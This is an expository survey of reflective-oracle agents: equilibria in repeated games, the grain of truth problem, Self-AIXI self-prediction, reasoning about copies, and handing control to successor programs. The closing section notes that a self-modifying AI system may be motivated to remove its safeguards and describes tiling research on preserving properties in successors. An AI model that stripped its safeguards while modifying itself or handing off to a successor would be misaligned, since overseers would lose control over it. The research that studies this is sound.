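A game with many steps is a machine that takes everyone's actions so far and outputs a percept for each player. All players act at the same time, and each sees only its own actions and percepts. For each player, the game and the other players together form a single environment, called that player's subjective environment.

Suppose two players play Matching Pennies repeatedly, and the first sees only whether it has won. The second flips a fair coin once, before the first round, and plays the resulting side in every round. In the first player's subjective environment, heads wins the first round with probability 1/2. If heads wins that round, it is certain to win every later round. The environment's probabilities are averages over everything the first player can't see, given what it has seen so far.

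A subjective environment doesn't depend on the player's own policy, which affects only how often each history occurs. Wyeth and colleagues verify this by writing out the conditional probabilities. The factors from the player's policy appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel.

We want every player to have an optimal policy for its subjective environment. This looks circular, since the first player's best policy depends on the second's, which depends on the first's. Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues resolve the circle by working with program texts. In a game with two players and two actions, the first player's program does the following:

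1. It gets the text of the game, of its own program and of the second player's program.
2. It combines the game with the second player's program to write a program for its subjective environment.
3. It writes the machine T that compares its two actions after the current history.
4. It makes one query about T and takes the action that the answer indicates.

The second player's program is the same with the roles reversed. The recursion theorem guarantees that programs can contain each other's text in this way. The first three steps only produce text, so the program soon reaches its query. T finds the second player's probabilities by binary search instead of simulating that player's reasoning.

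The recursion theorem alone would not be enough, because without an oracle the two programs would simulate each other forever. With the oracle, both programs halt, and the answers they get are consistent because the oracle is reflective. Each player's policy is then optimal given the others' actual policies, so the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

### Acting well where the game never goes

A Nash equilibrium in a game with several steps can depend on a threat that no one would carry out. Suppose a newcomer decides at the first step whether to enter a market. If it enters, an established firm decides at the second step whether to share the market or fight. All payoffs come at the end of the second step:

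| What happens | Newcomer's payoff | Established firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer stays out | 0.25 | 1 |
| The newcomer enters and the firm shares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The newcomer enters and the firm fights | 0 | 0 |

The newcomer and the firm are in a Nash equilibrium if the newcomer stays out and the firm plans to fight. The newcomer would lose by entering, and the firm loses nothing by planning to fight because it never has to. But if the newcomer did enter, the firm would do better to share. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if the players' strategies are still in equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points the game never reaches.

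If both players chose complete plans at the start, like the agents in the previous section, some reflective oracles would lead to the bad equilibrium. The firm's two plans are equally good when the newcomer stays out, so the oracle may answer that the firm should fight.

Agents that decide step by step don't have this problem. If the newcomer enters, the firm's program compares a value of 0.5 for sharing with 0 for fighting. If 1 stands for sharing, T outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the oracle must answer 1. The newcomer's program accounts for this and enters. Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is subgame perfect, because each policy is optimal after every history, even those with probability zero.

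This conclusion may not hold when players have hidden information. If a player sees something that the other players' policies rule out, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and doesn't determine what the player should believe about moves it couldn't see. The player's program still gets an answer to its query, but there may be no well-defined best action for the answer to match. The problem doesn't arise in games like the example, where every player knows what has happened so far and can work out the future directly from the game and the other programs.

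In repeated Matching Pennies with equal discounting, where both players see every move, each plays heads with probability 1/2 after every history. Many other repeated games have several subgame perfect equilibria, and the oracle again determines which one the players reach.

### How the proofs developed

These results took three papers and ten years to reach their present form:

| Result | Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015 | Leike and colleagues, 2016 | Wyeth and colleagues, 2025 |
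|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture is in the class | For weights that a program can estimate | For weights approximated from below, with a gap | For weights approximated from below |
| Optimal policies are in the class | Stated without proof | Proved for two actions | Proved for any finite number of actions |
| Informed agents reach a subgame perfect equilibrium | Described roughly | Stated, with the proof published separately | Proved using the recursion theorem |

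The gap in the second column concerns what a machine can do with an oracle that answers at random. Without an oracle, a machine can sample from a distribution if and only if a program can approximate the probability of each next symbol from below. The program does this by going through all possible sequences of coin flips and adding up the probabilities of those that lead to each output.

With a random oracle, the program would also need to know the probability of each answer, which the oracle doesn't reveal directly. It is therefore unclear whether every distribution that a machine can sample from can still be approximated in this way. Leike and colleagues wrote as if they all could. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish the two properties and use only the implication they can prove, that a machine can sample from any distribution it can approximate. To go from sampling to approximation, they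 rely on completions, which a machine can always estimate by binary search.

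## Do such agents learn to play an equilibrium?

Agents that know the game and one another's programs are in equilibrium from the first move, but players without this knowledge have no obvious reason to start in one. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who has noticed that the opponent usually plays rock. This player should play paper rather than choose each action with equal probability as the equilibrium requires. If such players reach an equilibrium, they must do so by learning.

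### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such agents learn to play an equilibrium under one condition. In their model, players repeat the same one-round game forever. Each player sees everyone's past actions and knows its own payoffs, but may not know the others' payoffs. It starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always maximizes its expected discounted reward.

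The condition is that every event with positive probability under the real strategies must also have positive probability under each player's beliefs. A player meets this condition if its beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning some positive weight, however small, on the strategies its opponents really use.

The theorem holds because a belief with a grain of truth dominates the true distribution, so the player's forecasts converge to the right probabilities, as a Solomonoff predictor's do. Once every player's forecasts are nearly right, each plays nearly a best reply to what the others are doing.

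The forecasts may stay wrong about situations that never arise. If two players always cooperate, for instance, neither finds out how the other would react to a defection. The theorem is therefore about the course of play, which in the long run is statistically close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player's strategy is an ε-best response to the others.

### The grain of truth problem

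It is hard for all players to meet the condition at once. Suppose every player's beliefs cover the same class of strategies. The first player plays a best reply to its beliefs, and if this reply is outside the class, the second player's beliefs may have no grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs over that class.

A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium works, but it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy a positive weight. The class of computable strategies is countable, but as with AIXI, the best reply to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable, so it is outside the class.

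Kalai and Lehrer's own example of a class that works comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each round has these payoffs, and the reward at step t has weight 2^−t:

| Payoff to the player | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.75 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 0.25 |

The class consists of "grim trigger" strategies, which all switch to permanent defection as soon as anyone defects. If no one has defected earlier, the strategy g₁₀ cooperates until round 10 and defects from then on, and the class contains one such strategy for each round. The strategy g∞ never defects first.

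Suppose a player thinks the opponent is using either g₁₀ or g∞. The best reply to g₁₀ is to defect in round 9, and the best reply to g∞ is to keep cooperating. With these payoffs, the player should keep cooperating if the probability of g∞ is above 0.6, and defect in round 9 if it is below. After a defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the player should too. The best reply is therefore g∞ or g₉, and both are in the class. Leike and colleagues note that the class contains a best reply for any prior the player has over the class.

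Two players with such priors converge to a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily one in which they cooperate. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only that players end up close to an equilibrium. Either they cooperate forever, or they both defect forever from some round on. If each is almost sure at the start that the other always defects, both defect in round 1, and everything they see afterward confirms their beliefs.

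Adding one more familiar strategy to the class breaks it. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Suppose a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to be using tit-for-tat or g₁, which always defects. Either way, the opponent's first action will show which it is. The player's best options are:

- **Cooperate in round 1.** This is worth 0.75 against tit-for-tat, with cooperation ever after, and 0.125 against g₁, for an average of about 0.44.
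- **Defect in round 1, then cooperate if the opponent cooperated.** Against tit-for-tat, the player gets 1, then 0 while the opponent copies the defection, then 0.75 in every later round, which is worth about 0.69. Against g₁ the player keeps defecting and gets 0.25. The average is about 0.47.

The second option is better, but no strategy in the class plays this way. Grim triggers never return to cooperation after a defection, and tit-for-tat never defects first. We could add the new strategy, but the larger class would allow new beliefs, and the best replies to those beliefs may be outside the larger class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

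### A class that contains its own best replies

Machines with a reflective oracle don't need to be more powerful than their hypotheses. The class of all strategies that machines with a given reflective oracle can play includes every computable strategy, such as tit-for-tat and the grim triggers. It also includes a mixture that dominates the class, by the construction of the machine Q in the previous section. If a player expects its opponents to act according to this mixture, a machine with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy for that player, so the best reply is in the class too.

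Leike and colleagues presented this solution in 2016 and left the proofs about several agents to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Wyeth and colleagues later found that the 2016 paper had not fully dealt with Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Leike and colleagues had not constructed the class of strategies explicitly or proved that the players meet the condition, and they had unnecessarily required every player to know that the others are Bayesian. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* establishes a similar property for agents that also predict themselves.

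Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof for repeated games with computable payoffs. Every player uses the dominating mixture as its belief about each opponent and plays a best reply to it. Then, for any ε, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs, because they don't assume that their opponents are rational.

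The theorem doesn't specify when this happens, but the error bound for predictors limits how often the forecasts can be bad. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 2^−1000 to the program an opponent is using, and there are two possible actions in each round. The expected sum of squared errors is then at most ½ · 1000 · ln 2, or about 347. The expected number of rounds in which the forecast misses the true probability by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 34,700, although these rounds may come at any time.

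In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic strategy among its best replies, so it never needs to randomize. But that strategy may be outside the class, and the players here let the oracle break exact ties.

### When the players do not know the game

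Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs and know that they are repeating a game. Leike and colleagues also consider reflective AIXIs that don't know what the game is or that anyone else is playing. Each agent's hypotheses include the real game, with the other players built in, so every agent still has a grain of truth, but the agents may fail to reach an equilibrium.

The failure comes from a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a particular policy leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. It still gives every other hypothesis positive weight.

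Leike and colleagues use Matching Pennies as their example. The first player, who wins when the pennies match, has a dogmatic prior in favor of repeating the cycle heads, heads, tails. The second player, who wins when they differ, has a dogmatic prior in favor of always playing heads. The first player then wins two rounds out of three, so the average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3.

Suppose each player assigns a probability of 0.9 to hell, so it expects at most 0.1 from departing from its policy. If the reward at step t has weight 2^−t, then once the players have learned the pattern of wins and losses, the first always expects at least 3/7 from continuing and the second at least 1/7. Both expect more from continuing than from departing, so neither ever changes its policy.

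They also never get evidence against hell. For every environment without a hell, there is a version with one that is identical until the player departs from its policy. As long as the player follows its policy, both versions assign the same probabilities to what it observes, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged.

The players are far from equilibrium. The first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. Both learn to predict everything they observe, but they have false beliefs about actions they never take. A player that knew the rules of Matching Pennies could not have these beliefs, because it would know that its past actions don't affect the payoffs.

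Leike and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about the priors, no meaningful convergence result is possible for Bayesian players in unknown games. A grain of truth ensures accurate forecasts only along the path the players actually follow.

### Thompson sampling

A player can avoid this trap by sometimes acting on hypotheses that it considers unlikely. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933, is a systematic way to do so:

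1. Draw one hypothesis at random, using the current posterior probabilities.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that hypothesis for a certain number of steps.
3. Update the probabilities on everything observed, and draw again.

Each round of sampling lasts k steps, where k is the effective horizon, the smallest number such that rewards more than k steps ahead carry at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. With weights of 2^−t and ε = 1/8, k is 3. The player lets ε shrink toward zero, so over time it follows each plan for longer and can test possibilities that take several moves to explore.

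If the first player in the example used Thompson sampling, each draw would have a 10% chance of producing a hypothesis without a hell. Suppose the policy for this hypothesis is to always play heads. The player then plays heads when the cycle requires tails, and wins. That single reward of 1 refutes every hypothesis that predicted a reward of 0 forever after a departure from the cycle.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. For every environment μ in the class, the expected value of

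V*(h) − V(h)

goes to zero over time, where h is the history so far, V*(h) is the best value that any policy can achieve in μ from then on, and V(h) is the value of the player's own policy. Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter proved this for single agents in 2016. Players who always maximize expected reward don't have this property in general, as the dogmatic priors show.

This notion of optimality ignores past losses. If hell exists and a Thompson sampler enters it, V*(h) is 0 from then on, so its policy counts as optimal. An asymptotically optimal player eventually does about as well as is still possible, which may be much worse than what was possible at the start.

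The proof that several Thompson samplers converge applies the single-agent result to each of them. Because of the oracle, each player's subjective environment is in the class, even though it contains the other samplers. The expected gap between V* and V therefore goes to zero. Since the gap is never negative, a small expected gap makes a large one unlikely. For example, if the expected gap is 0.001, the probability that the gap is 0.05 or more is at most 2%. So for any ε > 0, the probability that a player's policy is an ε-best response converges to 1. When all the players' policies are ε-best responses at the same time, the players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium.

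For this argument, the Thompson sampler must be a machine with the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it is when the prior's weights add up to 1 and a program can estimate them to any precision. The common prior 2^−K doesn't qualify. The machine Q avoids this problem for a mixture as a whole, but a Thompson sampler needs the individual weights to draw a hypothesis.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
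|---|---|---|
| How players choose | They maximize expected reward | They use Thompson sampling |
| What players know at the start | Their own payoffs, and that they will see every action | Nothing about the game or the other players |
| Which games | One computable round, repeated forever | Any game that a machine with the oracle can run |
| Result | With probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | The probability that each player's policy is an ε-best response converges to 1 |

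The equilibrium that agents reach in an unknown game is weaker than the subgame perfect equilibrium reached by agents who know the game. Thompson samplers typically don't learn what would happen after moves they have stopped making, so they may respond badly if they end up in such a situation. Leike and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since an agent can't learn about part of an environment without interacting with it.

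### Nachbar's theorem

Several economists had argued that rational players can't in general learn to play an equilibrium. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs will choose strategies that their opponents were certain they would not use. Wyeth and colleagues present the obstacle as four conditions that no class of strategies can meet together in games like Matching Pennies:

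- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping heads and tails, produce another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that takes only actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

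Matching Pennies shows roughly why these conditions conflict. Suppose the first player, who wants a match, has a deterministic best reply D. By symmetry, the second player's possible strategies include an "evil twin" of D, which computes D's move and plays the opposite. Against this opponent, D loses every round. But by learnability, the first player should learn to predict the evil twin's moves, and a best reply would then match them and win. So D can't be a best reply for a player who has learned to predict its opponent.

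The class built with a reflective oracle meets every condition except purity. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a strategy S that goes through a list of all machines, one per round. In round t, S queries the oracle about whether machine t would play heads with probability above 0.5 given the history so far, then plays the opposite of the action the answer indicates. If machine t is deterministic, the oracle's answer is correct, so S is certain to act differently from machine t in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore at some point takes an action that S has no chance of taking.

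S is on the list too. When its own turn comes, it makes the liar's query and flips a fair coin. An evil twin has the same difficulty. If a player's two actions are equally likely, a twin that queries which is more likely may get a random answer, and it can't reliably do the opposite of what the player does.

### Foster and Young's theorem

A theorem in Foster and Young's 2001 paper, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, makes no assumption about purity or the players' initial beliefs. The paper describes two people who play Matching Pennies every day for prizes. One plays for an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and the other for a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

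Suppose that after ten days, one player forecasts that the other will play heads with probability 0.127. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected utility, which for this forecast requires the player's utilities for the four outcomes to satisfy an equation. If the utilities were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of this would be zero. There are only countably many possible histories, and each leads to one forecast, so the probability that the two actions ever tie is also zero.

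Without ties, both players choose a definite action every day. Like the two deterministic programs in the first section, they can't both predict correctly and play their best replies, so every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

This simple version of the argument assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, for any learning rule that relies only on observed actions. In games like this one, if small random amounts change the payoffs before play begins, with probability 1 someone never learns to predict and play never comes close to equilibrium. An outside observer might not notice, because the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can still match the equilibrium.

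Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players' payoffs must be computable, so they can't be arbitrary real numbers. There are only countably many programs, so only countably many payoffs are computable, and a payoff drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them. Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost all payoffs, so the computable ones could all be exceptions.

They also argue that the oracle can produce exact ties. A player's beliefs include programs that never halt, and the oracle determines what these programs predict. Suppose a player is indifferent between its actions only if the opponent plays heads with probability 1/3. Suppose also that programs that always halt have 90% of the weight and give heads a probability of 0.3, while programs that never halt have the other 10%. The overall forecast can then be anything from 0.27 to 0.37, including exactly 1/3,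 depending on how the oracle completes the programs that never halt.

This reply explains how the players can learn to randomize, but the result depends heavily on the oracle, because the exact tie doesn't come from anything the players have observed. Any single oracle gives only one forecast for each history, so Foster and Young's argument applies to it if the payoffs come from a continuous range. Choosing a different oracle to fit the payoffs after nature has drawn them would make the forecasts depend on both players' exact payoffs, which Foster and Young exclude because no player could know its opponent's payoffs. The convergence theorem covers every game whose payoffs a program can compute, but its guarantee no longer holds after a random real-valued change to the payoffs, however small.

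### Kosoy's criticism

The convergence results also require all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, although they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts that reflective oracles show the grain of truth problem to be solvable, but doubts that they will lead to a final solution. Kosoy's main objections are:

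- **The oracle selects the equilibrium.** Choosing an oracle settles in advance which equilibrium the players will reach in every game. Realistic agents would have to use approximations, which would probably differ from agent to agent, and nothing guarantees that such agents would get along. Kosoy thinks a realistic model would include some kind of negotiation.
- **The method may be too specialized.** Other agents are just one example of an environment too complex for an agent to simulate. Kosoy expects a good theory to explain how agents deal with such environments in general, and sees no clear use for reflective oracles outside games.

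No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Kosoy considers this less serious because practical approximations may exist. Another concern is that an agent using Thompson sampling can give up reward over many horizons before converging.

Kosoy instead lets hypotheses be incomplete, meaning that they constrain what can happen without giving every event a probability. For example, a hypothesis might say that the second of two bits is always the opposite of the first, but leave the first bit open. An agent that can't simulate an equally powerful agent might still discover such regularities in that agent's behavior.

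An agent with incomplete hypotheses can't maximize expected reward, because it doesn't have all the probabilities. Kosoy proposes that it minimize its maximum regret, where regret is how much less a strategy earns than the best strategy would have. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for guessing the first bit correctly. If it always guesses 0, its regret is 1 when the bit is 1. If it guesses 0 or 1 with equal probability, its expected regret is never more than 0.5. The agent therefore has its own reason to randomize and doesn't need an oracle to do it.

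An agent that reapplies this rule after each observation may abandon its original plan, so Kosoy has the agent choose its entire policy in advance. In the proposal, Kosoy did not prove that such agents learn or that they reach an equilibrium when they play one another.

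## What can an agent conclude about its own actions, its copies and its successors?

An agent's own program is also a machine, and the agent can obtain the program's text by quining. It can therefore query the oracle about itself in the same ways as about its opponents. It can ask about its next action, other agents that run the same program, and a program that might replace it.

### Predicting one's own next action

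Before it acts, the agent that gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1 can find the probability of each action by binary search. It learns that it will take action 0 with probability 1, and knowing this doesn't interfere with its choice of action 0. The machines W(0) and W(1) substitute actions 0 and 1 for the agent's output, so the agent can still work out what it would get for action 1, even if it is certain not to take it.

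Suppose the agent asks whether it will take action 1 with probability above 0.5, then does the opposite of the answer. As with the liar, the agent takes each action half the time, and it gets $17.50 on average. The correct prediction was a probability of 0.5, so the agent hasn't refuted it.

A milder rule is to take the $20 unless the probability of doing so is above 0.9. By the same reasoning as for the liar, the probability is then exactly 0.9. The agent gets $19.50 on average, so refusing to be too predictable loses it 50 cents.

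The prediction is about the program before the oracle answers. Once the agent has the answer in memory, its next action is determined. The program together with that memory is a different machine, and the oracle gives a definite answer to a query about it.

### Replacing planning with self-prediction

AIXI's search through all possible futures takes a great deal of computation. Practical systems such as the game-playing program MuZero reduce the computation by training a model to predict the actions that a search would select. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts all its later actions instead of planning any of them.

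Self-AIXI predicts percepts with a mixture ξ over environments, as AIXI does, and predicts its own actions from its past ones with a mixture ζ over policies. The value of an action is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. This choice is at least as good as what ζ predicted, and it becomes new data for ζ, so the predicted policy should improve over time.

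Catt and colleagues also tested rough approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies that ζ covers. A similar requirement for environments is easy to meet, because one can add a mixture to its own class without changing the mixture's predictions. They suggest doing the same for policies and leave the details to future work. But adding Self-AIXI's policy to the class changes ζ, which in turn changes the policy, so the agent faces a grain of truth problem with itself.

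Wyeth and colleagues solve this part with a reflective oracle. They let ζ be the dominating mixture over all strategies that machines with the oracle can play. Self-AIXI can then use the oracle to choose its actions, as reflective AIXI does, so it is also such a machine and its policy is in the class.

The proof covers two settings. In the first, only the policies use the oracle, and the agent must be able to estimate ξ's forecasts without the oracle. This requirement restricts the environments, because no program can list all the environments whose forecasts a program can estimate. In the second setting, policies and environments share one oracle, which removes the restriction.

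### When an agent cannot count on its later actions

The convergence proof has a second condition, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong without it. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink.

Let staying be worth 0.5, swimming across 1, and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 1. Self-AIXI uses ζ to predict what it will do in the water. If ζ gives swimming a probability of 0.6, Self-AIXI values jumping at 0.6, so it jumps. Once in the water, it swims because swimming is worth more than drowning, and ζ learns from this. If ζ gives swimming a probability of only 0.4, Self-AIXI values jumping at 0.4, so it stays. It would have swum if it had jumped, but because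 it stays, ζ gets no evidence of this.

The condition concerns the gap between the best possible value and the value of behaving as ζ predicts. The expected gap after the worst next action must be less than 1/γ times the expected gap after the action the agent takes, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink at each step. With γ = 0.9, the first gap can be at most about 11% larger than the second. The condition fails for a single crossing, because jumping leaves a gap of 0.6, while staying leaves no gap, since there is nothing more to decide. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion, since it amounts to knowing, without ever having jumped, that you would swim.

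Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases. In August 2025, Wyeth and colleagues noted that nobody had shown this for any combination of policies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproved the conjecture a few months later. The proof uses a Solomonoff-style prior, which depends on the programming language used to measure program length. It constructs a language that makes the agent nearly certain that it will always go "up" and that it would return to "up" even after going "down" several times in a row. The agent then never converges to the best reply to its own beliefs, although those beliefs contain a grain of truth.

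The counterexample works with any oracle or none, so reflective oracles don't solve this part of the problem. It also works for agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead before relying on self-prediction. But it depends on a specially chosen language, and Self-AIXI may still converge with more natural ones.

There are two known ways to avoid the condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves convergence to a kind of equilibrium for agents that plan further and further ahead over time. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, keep the one-step choice but make Self-AIXI act at random a fixed fraction of the time.

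Random actions help because they give every sequence of actions some minimum probability. If the agent has two actions and acts at random 2% of the time, each action has a probability of at least 0.01, and any sequence of three actions has a probability of at least one in a million. The agent's forecasts for what really happens converge to the truth. The error in its forecast for any one of these sequences is at most about a million times the total error, so it goes to zero too. In the example, the agent eventually jumps by chance, swims, and learns that it will swim after jumping.

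To show that this leads to a good policy, Kim and Lee prove that the agent's shortfall from the optimum is at most the shortfall from its current choice plus γ times the expected shortfall at the next step. Applying this repeatedly for L steps bounds the total by a sum of one-step shortfalls plus a remainder of at most γᴸ, which is about 0.005 when γ = 0.9 and L = 50. The one-step shortfalls become small but don't vanish, because the agent never stops exploring. Self-AIXI therefore ends up within some ε of the optimum, where ε depends on the exploration rate.

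As with Thompson sampling, an agent can still count as optimal after a fatal mistake, such as sinking by chance. Catt and colleagues note that agents that meet stronger standards of success are certain to die, which is partly why they chose a weaker one.

Kim and Lee mainly study an agent called AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It predicts its future rewards directly from its history and next action. These rewards depend on its later behavior, so its class of hypotheses has to include a correct description of the results of its own policy. A reflective oracle again provides such a class, as long as the agent may break ties at random. If several AIQI agents play one another under these conditions, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

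Self-prediction also has an advantage over planning. Wyeth discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI assumes it will choose its later actions, so it would keep returning to these rooms, planning to behave properly each time. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that its plans fail there. The same doubt about its later actions also keeps the agent on its island.

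Wyeth tried to find out how much self-trust an agent needs to be close to optimal. Under the proposed theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment that it models correctly should be close to optimal if it is almost certain that it will keep choosing the best action by its own estimates. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

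### Copies of the same agent

If two copies of a causal agent play a symmetric game and both query the oracle with (E, 0.5), each gets the answer 1 with the same probability s. The two answers are independent, so the copies may act differently.

In the first game, both copies get utility 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Action 1 then has expected utility s and action 0 has 1 − s, so E outputs 1 with probability s. In the second game, both get utility 1 if they choose different actions, and E outputs 1 with probability 1 − s.

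The third game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If the opponent defects with probability s, defecting (action 1) has expected utility 1 − (2/3)s, and cooperating has 2/3 − (2/3)s. The difference is 1/3 for every s, so E outputs 1 with probability 2/3, and the oracle must answer 1.

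| Game | P(E = 1) | Consistent values of s | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win by matching | s | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 1 if s is 0 or 1, and 0.5 on average if s is 0.5 |
| Both win by differing | 1 − s | 0.5 | 0.5 on average |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

In the second game, the copies have the same goal but fail half the time, because nothing distinguishes them. Any difference between their queries makes a better solution possible. For instance, if one copy's program contains a label, the two comparison machines differ, and the oracle can answer 1 about one and 0 about the other, although 0.5 for both is still consistent.

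When two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can use binary search to find out that the other will certainly choose the same action. Each still defects, because W(a) changes only one player's action. An agent that treated its own action as evidence about its copy's action might cooperate.

### Which of several copies is the agent?

These agents know their place in the game, but reflective AIXI has to infer its place from its data. If a world contains several copies of the agent, a hypothesis must describe the world and specify which copy's percepts to output. Specifying the copy takes extra bits, each of which halves the hypothesis's weight.

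The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Incubator thought experiment shows the effect. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one man with a black beard. On heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white. The rooms are dark, and each man knows how the experiment works. How likely should a man in one of these rooms think tails is?

Suppose it takes one bit to specify the coin's result and, after heads, one more bit to specify the room. The hypotheses "tails", "heads, black beard" and "heads, white beard" then have weights in the ratio 2:1:1. In the dark, the probability of tails is 1/2. When the lights come on and a man sees that his beard is black, it rises to 2/3.

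These numbers follow from a rule philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, which divides each world's probability among its observers. The rival self-indication assumption gives more weight to worlds with more observers, and would make the probability of tails 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 in the light.

Reflective AIXI follows the self-sampling assumption only roughly, because some copies take fewer bits to specify than others. Specifying an arbitrary one of a million copies takes about 20 bits, but specifying "the first one" might take only a few. The agent therefore gives more weight to being a copy with a short description. The exact weights depend on how the shortest programs describe worlds and the places in them, and nobody has worked this out in general.

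If an agent's own action determines whether copies of it exist, its choice may depend on the oracle. Suppose an agent faces a lever that, when the original agent pulls it, creates copies in identical rooms with their own levers. Leaving the lever alone is worth 0.5 to the original or a copy. Pulling it is worth 1 to a copy and 0 to the original. If the copies exist, the hypotheses that the agent is a copy have three times the weight of the hypothesis that it is the original.

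Let s be the probability that the agent pulls the lever. It can be a copy only if the original pulled, so the probability that it is a copy is 3s/(1 + 3s), and this is also the expected utility of pulling. There are three consistent solutions:

- **s = 1.** The agent is a copy with probability 3/4, so pulling is better.
- **s = 0.** The agent is certainly the original, so leaving the lever alone is better.
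- **s = 1/3.** The agent is a copy with probability 1/2, and the two actions are equally good.

When the agent compares its actions, it follows causal decision theory and treats the probability that it is a copy as fixed, even though that probability depends on how it chooses.

Problems in which an agent loses its memory don't fit this model directly, because reflective AIXI always has its entire history. An environment can represent memory loss by starting a new copy of the agent with the altered history and crediting the copy's rewards to the original.

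### Handing over to a successor

An agent may also be able to hand control to another program. Demski explains in *Understanding Trust* that this matters for AI safety because a system that starts with safeguards may be motivated to remove them when it modifies itself. Researchers therefore look for properties that an agent will preserve in its successors, and call this preservation "tiling".

An agent with a reflective oracle can evaluate handing its job to a successor the same way it evaluates any other action. Suppose action 0 is doing the job itself, with expected utility 0.6, and action 1 is starting a successor program, with expected utility 0.7. W(1) runs the world with the successor in charge. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55. Because this exceeds 1/2, the oracle must answer 1, and the agent hands over the job.

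The agent uses its own utility function to rate what happens when the successor runs, regardless of what the successor is trying to achieve. The successor may also use the oracle, and it may be able to choose a successor of its own. If it would hand over to a third program worth 0.8, W(1) includes that decision, so the first agent values handing over at 0.8.

Agents that rely on proofs have much more trouble concluding that their successors are safe. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. To show that the successor is safe, it would have to prove that whatever the system proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem states that if a system like this proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. The system can therefore prove such a statement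 only when it can also prove S, so if it is consistent, it can't prove its own reliability in general. The agent could give its successor a weaker system that it can prove reliable, but the next successor would need an even weaker one.

The agent with an oracle avoids this obstacle because it never needs to show that its successor reasons soundly. It asks the oracle which of two expected utilities is larger, and the answer is correct by the definition of a reflective oracle. This result depends on several assumptions.

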